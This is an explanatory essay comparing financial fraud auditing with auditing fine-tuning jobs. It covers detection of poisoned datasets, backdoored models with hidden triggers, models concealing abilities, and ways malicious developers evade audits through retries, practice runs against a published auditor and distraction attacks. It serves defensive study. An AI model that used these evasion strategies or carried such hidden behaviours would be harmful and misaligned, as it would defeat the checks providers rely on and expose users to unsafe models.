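Egler and colleagues dealt with this through the summariser, which uses a cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, to read the whole file block by block. The agent receives an overview and the full text of the suspicious lines, so it can use those lines to test the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues intended the tool to supplement the agent's own reading, not replace it.

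The summariser led the agent to the ten harmful examples, which it had seldom found without help. At a 5% false positive rate, adding the summariser to reading and querying raised the detection rate across all eight attacks by 10.7 percentage points, or about 17 more detections in 160 audits. Twenty of the 160 audits were of the job with ten harmful examples, so that job could explain the whole gain.

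Full coverage can make up for a mediocre reader. Suppose Haiku recognises a harmful example only 26% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the ten to the agent is

1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

which is as good as a perfect reader who sees 260 examples at random. But the mistakes probably aren't independent. The ten examples resemble each other, and a model that sees nothing wrong with one of them is likely to overlook the rest.

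The cost of reading the whole file should also stay manageable. Having a small model read text normally costs much less than a provider charges to train on it, and both costs rise in proportion to the file's length. Reading everything is therefore a better default for a provider than designing a clever sample.

Reading every example does not help if each one looks harmless. In the job with number sequences, a perfect reader would see only numbers. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that mixing in even 1% of selected harmless-looking examples can make a model significantly more harmful. In cases like these, an auditor has to look for evidence in the finished model.

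Haiku fails less completely on coded text. It may be unable to decode a cipher, but it only has to flag the line as strange, since the agent can decode it. A code that reads like ordinary writing is harder to catch, because a weak model may find nothing to flag.

Haiku's instructions also contain something close to the $5,000 threshold. They tell it to report genuine safety concerns, "not minor issues", and it judges one block at a time. A pattern that looks trivial in each block may never reach the agent, even if it runs through the whole file. Simple counts over the full dataset, such as which phrases recur unusually often, could catch some of these patterns with very little compute, much as a Benford test can reveal unusual patterns across a ledger.

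With a submitted model, even full coverage extends only to the file that the developer chose to hand over.

### Whether materiality has a counterpart

Materiality works in accounting because small falsehoods usually do little damage. An investor who believes a company earned $15.01 million when it earned $15 million will make much the same decisions.

Auditors have to consider the nature of a misstatement as well as its size. A misstatement of a few thousand dollars can turn a small loss into a small profit, or keep a company within the terms of a loan. Even a small fraud by a senior manager usually counts as material.

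Small amounts matter more often in fine-tuning than in financial statements. Ten examples can change how a model answers requests on subjects that none of them mention, so 1% of a dataset may cause most of the harm. A provider that tolerated a small percentage of harmful examples, as an auditor tolerates a small percentage of misstatement, would let such jobs through.

A limit on the number of harmful examples would make more sense than a limit on their share. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, harmful examples had no effect if there were too few of them, so there seems to be some minimum. But they studied a narrow range of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data. Until somebody knows the minimum for each kind of harm, it is prudent to investigate even a single suspicious example, much as an auditor investigates even a small fraud by a chief executive.

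The finished model's behaviour is a better counterpart to materiality. A model that reliably answers dangerous questions with detailed instructions is a serious problem, but a single vague answer is little more harmful than a library book. Egler and colleagues told their agent to consider this difference, and OpenAI's automatic checks block a model only if too many of its answers fail.

A limit on the share of bad answers can hide a problem, just as a limit on the share of bad data can. A model that misbehaves mainly when it sees a marker from its training data would look nearly normal on average across many mostly ordinary requests. A provider would do better to set its limit on the worst behaviour the auditing agent can elicit. This would cause more false alarms, since a capable agent can get some harmful answers out of harmless models too.

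## Comparing accounts, and models, with what was expected

An auditor can suspect fraud without having seen a false entry. Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms, fills 70% of them on an average night and charges $120 per room per night. Its room revenue for the year should be about $3.07 million. If the accounts show $4 million, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate.

Auditors call this comparison an analytical procedure. The auditor predicts a figure from other information, decides how large a difference to tolerate, and investigates anything larger. These are the "broad checks" in the audit risk calculation. They take little work, and they can point to items missing from the records, which a sample of recorded entries would never include. For example, interest payments that look too high for the recorded loans suggest that the company has left a loan out.

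The prediction must be independent of the figure under test. In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed replacing a 1989 standard on these procedures, according to Kreston Global's *PCAOB proposes replacing interim standard on substantive analytical procedures* (2024). The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Proposed AS 2305* lists a ban on "circular auditing", in which the auditor bases the prediction on the company's own version of the figure. If the hotel's manager works backwards from the false $4 million and gives the auditor an occupancy rate of 91%, the prediction will match the accounts.

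When a difference does appear, the auditor usually asks managers about it. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14* tells auditors to corroborate the explanation.

### Why last year's figure is a poor guide

Managers who falsify accounts know roughly what the auditor will compare them with. Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million last year. Its industry then shrinks by 12%, and its real revenue falls to $88 million. The managers invent $15 million of sales and report $103 million. Growth of 3% looks unremarkable, and if they invent matching costs, the profit margin stays the same. Only a comparison with the industry reveals the gap of 15 percentage points. A year later, the auditor uses the false $103 million as the baseline for the next prediction.

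NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* describes research in which Brazel, Jones and Lian surveyed 30 auditors. The auditors' two most common benchmarks were last year's figures and relationships within the client's own accounts. The researchers then tested the benchmarks on 429 frauds that the SEC had documented between 1994 and 2014, and on companies that had not committed fraud. Neither of the two was a good indicator of fraud, and at times they didn't work at all. The best indicator was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's. When revenue fell across a whole industry, some companies had committed fraud to hide that theirs had fallen too.

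Fraudulent companies outgrew their industry by an average of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for other companies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. Only 40% of the surveyed auditors used industry data when planning an audit.

### Staff, shops and floor space

Managers also have less control over measures of a company's physical size. They can misreport the number of shops, but an auditor can visit the shops. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) took companies that the SEC had charged with falsifying revenue in an annual report and matched each one with a competitor. It compared revenue growth with growth in non-financial measures, from the year before the fraud to the first year of the fraud.

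A comparison of revenue growth with staff growth covered 110 fraudulent companies and 110 others. NC State's *Failing The Sniff Test* reports that revenue grew about 20 percentage points faster than staff at the fraudulent companies and about 4 points faster at the others. A second comparison used industry-specific measures, such as floor space or the number of shops, and covered 50 companies of each kind. The gap in growth rates still helped to distinguish the two groups in a statistical model that already included other known warning signs.

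The difference is large, but it is between averages. Some honest companies also grow much faster than their workforce, for example by raising prices. Brazel told the journalist Cheryl Meyer that a gap of about 10% is no cause for concern, while 20% or more deserves a look. A 20-point cut-off would probably miss many fraudulent companies, because 20 points was their average gap between revenue and staff growth. The sample also contains only frauds that the SEC found, and it may have found them partly because their gaps were so large.

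Auditors make little use of these measures anyway. Brazel and Schmidt note that earlier research found auditors were, on average, not good at spotting such gaps. In *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures* (Brazel, Jones and Prawitt, 2014), a high risk of fraud alone did not make auditors think more about an inconsistent measure. They reacted appropriately when prompted to consider it, and the prompt had more effect when the fraud risk was high.

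### Subtracting one set of weights from another

A provider that hosts a fine-tuning job has a much better baseline than the hotel's auditor, because it still has the original model from before training. The auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues uses this baseline by querying both the original and the fine-tuned model. The provider can also compare the two models' weights.

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix converts one list of numbers, representing the text so far, into another list. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

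ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

If *a* is the list of numbers going into the matrix, ΔW × *a* is exactly how much training has changed the matrix's output. ΔW is easy to compute by subtraction but impossible to read, because one matrix in a medium-sized model can hold more than 16 million numbers, and training may have changed nearly all of them slightly.

A singular value decomposition looks for simple patterns in this mass of small changes. It rewrites the difference as a sum:

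ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is the input pattern that sets off the change, u is the direction in which the change pushes the output, and σ is the strength of the change. For example, if the difference matrix has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), a single term accounts for all four changes, with v proportional to (1, 2), u proportional to (2, 1), and σ equal to 5. Real differences need many terms, but the decomposition puts the strongest first, so an auditor can keep the first few and ignore the rest.

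Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, kept the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer of a model, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. To find out what each direction does, they ran a million conversations through each of three widely used open models. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations in which the model's internal activity pointed most strongly along it and the ten in which the activity pointed most strongly the opposite way. GPT-5.1 described what those conversations had in common in at most ten words.

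For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhong and Raghunathan checked this by giving the models 50 prompts that might suit an emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method therefore pointed to a real habit of Qwen's that Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented. However, the number of these descriptions didn't predict which of the other two models used more emoji.

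### Flagging inputs while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the same directions to flag unusual inputs. They recorded the highest and lowest alignment with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that fell outside the range. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low for a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million inputs. This assumes that the traffic stays much the same, but a new group of customers could change it.

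They tested the alarm on models with a hidden trigger that switches off refusals, and on models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Models | Relevant inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden trigger, small add-on to the weights | 5 | 67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Hidden trigger, all weights trained | 45 | 93% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
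| Hidden trigger, falsified human feedback | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Forgetting a subject | 3 | 36% to 95% | 0.74% to 1.79% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the results for hidden triggers as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the one model at 67%. They think that model's trigger overlapped with the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. A rerun with a different trigger did much better.

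These figures measure something different from the auditing agent's 56.2%, although they look far better. The agent decided whether to flag a model before anyone used it, whereas the alarm flags single inputs to a running model, so it reacts only once somebody uses the trigger. To use the alarm before release, an auditor would have to find an input that sets it off, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their open-ended audit cannot find a trigger that never appears in the conversations. The alarm is better suited to a provider that monitors finished models on its own computers.

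### Reading a model's activity on unrelated text

Other researchers compare the two models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, as the models process the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 random pieces of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five words or word fragments. They translated the average difference into related words, and also added an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes began to write about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

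An agent based on GPT-5 used activation results to try to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. With five queries to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 queries. The agent with the activation results got most of the exact details right for only 30% of the models. All 33 models had learned something unusual, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

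One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The agent identified the preference from the activation differences alone. Egler and colleagues' agent did worst on a job of this type. One model with a harmless preference isn't much evidence, but it suggests that a provider should examine the model's internals when the data reveal nothing.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the scores each model gives to every possible next word or fragment. It runs both models over ordinary web text, records which words fine-tuning has boosted most at each point, and counts which of them appear most often. For example, "cake" may rise slightly in the rankings even in a sentence about something else, long before the model would write it. In models with planted biases, one pass over the text found words related to more than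 a third of the biases. Most of the biases stayed hidden, but the words give a lead to an auditor who would otherwise have to guess what to ask.

### Testing whether behaviour has changed

A provider may want to know only whether a model's behaviour has shifted. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The test gives the same prompts to the model's earlier and later versions and scores every answer for one quality, such as toxicity.

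The test works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets repeatedly that the two sets of scores will differ in a predictable way. If the models behave identically, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The test reports a change when the gambler reaches $20, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

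Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, saving ten versions of each. The test, which compares two sets of answers, detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts. When both sets came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

But those false alarms concern models that hadn't changed at all. Richter and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on five collections of ordinary tasks. Average toxicity rose, and at the strictest setting the test flagged all five models every time. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences moved furthest from the original, further than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. If a provider regards such jobs as harmless, its false positive rate at this setting could be close to 100%. The auditor can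 set the test to ignore small shifts, but it will then miss small harmful ones. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for behaviour confined to rare prompts, since it measures the overall pattern of scores.

### How much change to expect

Developers pay for fine-tuning because they want the model to change, so an auditor can use the original model as a baseline but can't expect the fine-tuned model to match it. The auditor has to decide whether the change is the kind the developer's stated purpose would produce.

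The research on industry growth suggests a way to do this. A provider that has trained 500 customer-service models knows how such training usually changes the weights, and it could look for a job whose changes are different. The developer of that job may have chosen every example in its dataset, but has no control over the other 499 datasets. None of the studies of weights and activations seems to have tried this, though a large provider would have the data.

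Even a clear change can be hard to interpret. Zhong and Raghunathan found that between 47% and 67% of the descriptions for each model contained the word "multilingual", which is of very little use to an auditor. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data they sampled, but no direction's description mentioned it, so the directions don't cover everything in the dataset. Kocher and colleagues separated the changes in one model into topics, including cakes and code. Another topic consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the invented training documents had headings in capitals. An auditor who didn't know about the headings might spend hours investigating that topic.

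The provider should probably run these comparisons automatically and show the auditing agent the results, as Minder and colleagues did, because accountants often needed a prompt to use non-financial measures and the agents in *AuditBench* underused their tools.

### Test models and real jobs

Most of the test models learned one narrow thing from data about little else, which, as Minder and colleagues emphasise, makes the traces unusually strong. When they mixed ordinary text into the training data, the traces faded. With equal amounts of ordinary and special text, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Kocher and colleagues' method did better than activation differences at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special text, but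 a real fine-tuning job may be more varied still.

How well comparing models works also depends on how the model learned the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* kept only the strongest direction of the weight difference for each of the 56 *AuditBench* models. This helped substantially with models that had learned from invented documents, but hardly at all with those that had learned from example conversations. *AuditBench* reports that results on one type of training often fail to carry over to another, and that nobody knows which type best represents the models auditors will face. Developers who use hosted services mostly supply example conversations, so the weaker result is probably more relevant.

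### When the original model is missing

If the developer of a submitted model names the wrong original, the subtraction mixes the effects of fine-tuning with every other difference between the two models. When the true original isn't available, an approximate baseline is sometimes enough. Minder and colleagues' agent did about as well when they compared fine-tuned chatbots with the raw models from before chat training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a model instructed to behave safely can stand in for a missing original. Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the finished weights without a baseline. Their method detected everything in some models but did little better than chance in others, and an auditor would have no obvious way to tell which type a new model was.

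### Knowing what to look for

Many comparisons work best when the auditor already has a suspicion. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of nearly identical models in which one model had a hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team had to identify it. With hints, the second team identified the bad image-recognition model every time with one family of methods. For language models, it found no method that was effective without hints. Kocher and colleagues describe a similar exercise in which auditors had to distinguish ordinary models from ones that concealed their abilities, and classified only one model in five correctly.

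*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model has a suspected behaviour. The auditor trains a small part of the model, between 3% and 25% of its weights, to show the behaviour. A model that already has it learns it in fewer steps. The test distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they came from. But the auditor has to run a separate test for each suspected behaviour, and training too many of the weights makes the difference disappear.

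Better tools will not remove this problem entirely, because theorists have proved, under common cryptographic assumptions, that some models can contain behaviours that no efficient inspection would find.

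## An opponent who plans around the audit

A billing clerk who mistypes invoices makes the same mistakes whether or not an auditor will check them. A finance director who wants to invent sales can work out which accounts the auditor usually tests and put the false sales somewhere else. An auditor can therefore estimate the risk of error before planning the audit, but the risk of fraud depends partly on the plan. The audit risk model leaves this out because it takes inherent risk as given before the auditor chooses any tests. A malicious developer who knows how a provider audits fine-tuning jobs can plan around the audit in the same way.

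### A simple inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. In a simple version, a manager and an auditor each choose without seeing the other's choice. The manager gains g from an undetected fraud, loses f if caught, and gets nothing for staying honest. The auditor can run an extended test, which costs c and catches a fraud with probability d. A missed fraud costs the auditor L, for instance in lawsuits and lost clients.

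| | Auditor runs the test | Auditor skips the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager commits fraud | Manager expects (1 − d)g − df; auditor expects −c − (1 − d)L | Manager gets g; auditor loses L |
| Manager stays honest | Manager gets 0; auditor loses c | Both get 0 |

Neither the auditor nor the manager can settle on one choice. If the auditor always tests, the manager stays honest and the tests waste money. If the auditor stops testing, the manager commits fraud. The stable solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing strategy.

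Let t be the probability that the auditor runs the test. The auditor catches a fraud with probability td, so the manager's expected gain from fraud is

g(1 − td) − f × td = g − td(g + f)

Honesty is worth 0, so the manager is indifferent when

t = g / (d(g + f))

Now let p be the probability of fraud. The test costs c and saves the auditor L with probability pd, so the auditor is indifferent when c = pdL, or

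p = c / (dL)

With g = 2, f = 8, d = 0.5, c = 1 and L = 100, t is 2 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.4 and p is 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.02. The auditor runs the test 40% of the time, and the manager commits fraud 2% of the time.

If a new law raises the penalty f from 8 to 18, the amount of testing t halves to 2 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.2. The fraud rate p stays at 0.02 because it depends only on the auditor's costs. If fraud became rarer than 2%, testing would cost more than it saved, and the auditor would cut back until fraud was profitable again.

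The auditor's detection rate in equilibrium is td = g / (g + f). It falls from 20% to 10% when the penalty rises, so undetected fraud increases slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8%. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove that auditors are incompetent, because heavy penalties would produce one even if every auditor made the best possible choice. A better test reduces fraud but doesn't raise the detection rate, because auditors use it less often. Doubling d to 1 would halve the fraud rate, p, to 1%.

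This solution holds only if dL is greater than c and f/g is greater than (1 − d)/d. Both conditions hold in the example, where dL is 50, c is 1, f/g is 4 and (1 − d)/d is 1. If dL were less than c, the auditor would never run the test, even if fraud were certain, so the manager would always commit fraud. If f/g were too low, the manager would commit fraud even if the auditor always ran the test.

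### How people play the game

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction about penalties on 196 people in a Leipzig laboratory. Half could steal money from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief. A theft earned 5 points. A detected thief lost 6 points under the low penalty and 25 under the high one. Everyone played 15 rounds with each penalty. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

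Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people don't reason as thoroughly as the theory assumes. In a related article, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Rauhut adds that people learn only slowly in these situations. Harsher penalties may therefore deter real managers more than the theory predicts, though a professional criminal with years of experience might behave more as it predicts.

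Experiments on auditing suggest that auditors also fall short of the theory. Bloomfield reported in 1997 that people playing auditors had more trouble assessing the risk of fraud when their best strategy was highly sensitive to that assessment. They had particular trouble when the auditor faced high legal liability and the client had strong internal controls. The simple game suggests why liability matters. Each percentage point of fraud risk raises the value of the test by 0.5, half its cost, when L is 100, but by only 0.05 when L is 10. A small misjudgement of the risk therefore costs an auditor with high liability much more.

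In *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, Bowlin (2011) had participants play auditors and managers. The auditors divided their effort among several accounts, concentrating on those where error was likely and neglecting those that looked safe. The managers noticed, and falsified the safe-looking accounts more often. When Bowlin asked the auditors to predict what managers would expect and how they would respond, the auditors put more effort into the low-risk accounts. A dissertation with the same design, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, reports that auditors who received such a prompt used more resources overall and put almost all of the increase into low-risk accounts.

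A more recent experiment, *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, suggests that comparing accounts is part of the problem. When accounts differed in their risk of error, auditors divided their effort based on that difference and gave relatively little attention to managers' incentives.

These experiments used simplified games. In *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009) instead asked practising audit managers to plan an audit for a case with a high risk of fraud. A panel of fraud experts had already identified which changes to the standard plan would be effective. Auditors chose better changes if they first considered how the client might be concealing a fraud, or if they brainstormed in a group. Doing both was not significantly better than doing one. This is stronger evidence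 about real auditors, but the study measured how closely their plans matched the experts' advice and did not test whether they would catch more frauds.

Managers can also plan for what happens if the auditor finds the misstatement. *Error or Fraud?* (2020) describes experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers preferred leaving a transaction out to recording it wrongly, because an omission looks less deliberate. According to the American Accounting Association, the auditors did see omissions as less intentional and responded to them less sceptically. A malicious developer could also claim that the damage was accidental, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it.

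### The rule that auditors must be unpredictable

Auditing standards respond to this problem by requiring some unpredictability. The fraud standard issued by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, for example, requires it in the nature, timing and extent of audit procedures, because people who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal a fraud. It suggests testing accounts that are too small to be material, visiting locations unannounced, changing the sampling method, or doing a test at an unexpected time of year. *Increase your fraud auditing effectiveness by being unpredictable!* (McKee, 2006) lists 17 such methods.

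In the inspection game, choosing accounts at random can remove the manager's expected gain from fraud without adding to the auditor's work. An auditor has time to test 40 of 100 similar accounts, and the payoffs are the same as before. If the manager knows which 40, a fraud in any of the other 60 gains 2 at no risk. If the auditor draws the 40 at random, a fraud in any account has a 20% chance of detection and an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.

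However, the standard leaves the amount of unpredictability to professional judgement and does not require random draws, so an auditor could arguably comply by changing one minor test each year. In *Facilitating Investor Participation at the Standard-Setting Table*, a speech giving his personal views, PCAOB board member J. Robert Brown reviewed research suggesting that audits often remain predictable. Audit plans may identify the same fraud risks every year. Auditors who see a higher risk tend to enlarge their samples instead of changing the kind of test. When they search the ledger for suspicious entries, they may use the same filters each time or rotate them in a predictable order.

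Some of this comes from the standards themselves. Auditors must presume that revenue is at risk of fraud, which gives a manager a reason to falsify something else. Brown did not say how many audits break the rule, but he suggested that the PCAOB could examine unpredictability more often in its inspections. He also admitted that more unpredictability might not increase detection, and thought its main benefit might be to deter managers from attempting fraud.

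Auditors can increase that benefit by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In the mixed equilibrium above, the auditor expects to lose 2 per audit, whether or not they run the test. If the auditor could credibly promise to test slightly more than 40% of the time, the manager would no longer gain from fraud, and the auditor's expected loss would fall to about 0.4, all of it from running the tests. The announcement doesn't help the manager, because it reveals only the probability of a test and not whether one is coming.

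The promise is hard to keep because, after several years without a fraud, the tests look like a waste of money and the auditor will be tempted to drop them.

Sealy and Simon tested a less precise kind of announcement, according to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025). Managers were less likely to commit fraud if they learned that their auditors tried to anticipate them, and they considered fraud less risky if the auditors seemed to be repeating last year's steps. But the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* reports that managers who committed fraud anyway put more effort into hiding it. Announcing that auditors will try to anticipate managers could therefore reduce both the number of frauds and the share of frauds that auditors catch.

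### Auditing every fine-tuning job

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can make a more credible promise than an accounting firm, because it can write the audit into the software that releases finished models. It can also afford to audit every job, since a basic audit by Egler and colleagues' agent costs about $1. Suppose that an audit with the full set of tools costs $10 and catches 56.2% of harmful jobs, and that releasing a harmful model costs the provider $100,000. If we ignore false alarms, the formula c/(dL) implies that a job is worth auditing when its chance of being harmful exceeds about one in 5,600.

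If the provider audits everything, t is 1 and the developer no longer has to guess whether an audit will happen. A harmful job is worth (1 − d)g − df to the developer, so the audit deters only if

f/g ≥ (1 − d)/d

| Detection rate | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 |
| 49.4% | 1.02 |
| 56.2% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

At a detection rate of 56.2%, a developer who expects to gain $10,000 from a harmful model must stand to lose at least about $7,800 if caught to be deterred. The gain is how much more the provider's model is worth to the developer than the best model available without an audit. If a freely downloadable model would do nearly as well, the gain is small and a modest penalty is enough.

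The developer also chooses the attack, so deterrence depends on the detection rate for the attack the developer thinks is least likely to be caught, not on the 56.2% average. If that rate is 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the gain. The managers in Bowlin's study made a similar choice when they falsified the accounts that auditors were neglecting.

The provider again has to choose whom to test once it adds anything expensive, such as a review by human experts. Suppose the penalty f is half the developer's gain g. To deter the developer, the provider needs a detection rate of g/(g + f), or about 67%. If the ordinary audit catches 56.2% of harmful jobs and an intensive one would catch 90%, the provider has to audit about 31% of jobs intensively. It should choose at least some of these at random, because if it picked only the jobs with the highest risk scores, a developer who can get a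 low score would never face an intensive audit.

The prompts that helped human auditors might also help the agent. Egler and colleagues told it to form specific suspicions and test them. A provider could also ask the agent how a developer who had read its instructions would have prepared the job, then compare detection and false positive rates with and without that question.

### Repeated submissions

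An imperfect audit can't deter a developer who loses nothing when a job is rejected. If f is 0, a harmful job is worth (1 − d)g to the developer, which is positive for any detection rate d below 100%.

A rejected developer can also try again. If each audit is independent and has a 56.2% chance of flagging the job, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.562ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
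| --- | --- |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.7% |

To keep the chance below 10% over three attempts, an audit would need a detection rate of about 97%.

A manager who doesn't know what the auditor will test has to worry, because one discovery can end a career. But unpredictability can help a developer who can retry freely, because they can keep submitting a job until an audit passes it. Verdicts do sometimes change between runs. The developer on OpenAI's forum repeated a job that had passed, and it failed the safety checks.

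However, the audits are unlikely to be fully independent. Some harmful jobs are easier to recognise than others, so a job that the agent flags once is likely to be flagged again. In the extreme case, the agent always flags 56.2% of harmful jobs and never flags the rest, so retrying the same job doesn't help and the chance of success stays at 44%. In a less extreme case, the agent might flag half of harmful jobs 90% of the time and the other half 22.4% of the time. The average would still be 56.2%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts passes would be 63%, compared with 82% if the audits were fully independent. Egler and colleagues found that scores varied between audits of the same job, which suggests that the actual chance over three attempts is between 44% and 82%.

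Dependence between attempts could also help the developer. A developer who learns from each rejection and changes the job may face a lower detection rate every time. If the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 40% and then to 25%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 94%.

If someone resubmits the same dataset, the provider can return the earlier score instead of running a new audit, which prevents the simplest kind of retry. A slightly altered dataset requires more judgement, but the provider could give the agent the reports on the account's previous rejections so it can look for the same problem. To do this, the provider must keep those reports, not just the pass or fail that Microsoft's checks record.

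The provider can also run three independent audits and reject the job if any of them flags it. This raises the detection rate to 1 − 0.438³, or about 92%, and cuts the developer's chance of success over three attempts from 82% to 23%. It also raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 3%. The real gains would probably be smaller, because audits by the same agent may well share blind spots.

### Making a rejection costly

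Even without a penalty, attempts cost money. If each attempt costs k and the detection rate is d, getting one harmful job through independent audits costs an average of k/(1 − d). The average training job in the experiment by Egler and colleagues cost $120, so at a detection rate of 56.2% a success would cost about $274, provided that the developer also pays for rejected jobs. The ten-example job that Stanford HAI described cost only $0.20, which would bring the cost of a success below 50 cents. Neither amount would stop a developer who seriously wants a harmful model.

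An account ban can be a much larger penalty, depending on who the developer is. A software company that runs its products on the provider's models could lose its business, while someone who opened an account that morning under a false name loses almost nothing. Identity checks make bans effective against such a person, who then needs another identity for each new attempt. If a usable identity costs $500, the average cost of a success rises to about $1,140. That would deter casual misuse but probably not an organised criminal group. If the checks also let the provider report serious cases to the police, developers could face a much larger penalty still.

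A provider can also limit who gets an account. OpenAI has closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations, so a banned developer can't just register another one and try again. This restriction has a serious drawback, though, because it also excludes every honest newcomer.

A developer banned by one provider can take a fine-tuning job to another. Accounting firms partly address this problem by asking a client's previous auditor about the client. Providers could similarly warn each other about confirmed cases. But a mistaken warning could shut an honest developer out of several services at once, and even a 1% false positive rate would produce some mistakes. A high score should be enough to hold back a model, but a ban or a warning to other companies needs stronger evidence, such as the findings of a human reviewer who has heard the developer's side.

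### What to publish and what to keep secret

Egler and colleagues released their auditing agent to the public, including its instructions, so other researchers can check the results and improve the agent. The release also lets a developer practice by running the agent on a job before submitting it, without the provider seeing. Egler and colleagues expect new attacks that try to confuse or distract the agent. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

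Publishing an audit method does less damage if the provider uses a version that differs from the published one. The provider could publish the general method and its measured detection rate while withholding the threshold, some of the test prompts and the choice of jobs for intensive audits. It could also vary the tests between jobs, so passing a practice audit would not guarantee passing the real one. For financial audits, Brown similarly encouraged audit committees to discuss the need for unpredictability with their auditors, but not the specific procedures.

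Undisclosed tests don't stay secret indefinitely. The PCAOB keeps its monitoring of audits confidential, but *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* presents a model that uses only public data to predict which clients of the four largest accounting firms will have their audits inspected. The predictions closely matched actual inspections in data from KPMG, one of those firms. Developers who submit many jobs could learn about a provider's tests in a similar way, by comparing the jobs that pass with the ones that fail. A random choice is harder to predict because past choices don't reveal the next one.

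Explaining a rejection raises the same problem. An honest developer whose model has lost some of its safeguards needs to know what went wrong to fix it, but a malicious one can use the same details to prepare the next attempt. A provider could give fuller explanations to established customers with verified identities, who have more to lose if they misuse the details.

Keeping the tests secret matters even more for submitted models. The developer can train many versions on private computers, run a published auditor on each, and submit only one that passes. The auditor has no record of the versions that failed, so it can't count the attempts or let an earlier failing verdict stand. Tests that the developer has never seen are the main protection left, and each use may reveal something about them.

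## Judging rare events

An auditor who had investigated 50 frauds would find it easier to anticipate the next dishonest manager. Hardly any auditor has that experience, because most seldom encounter fraud and may never find out when they miss it.

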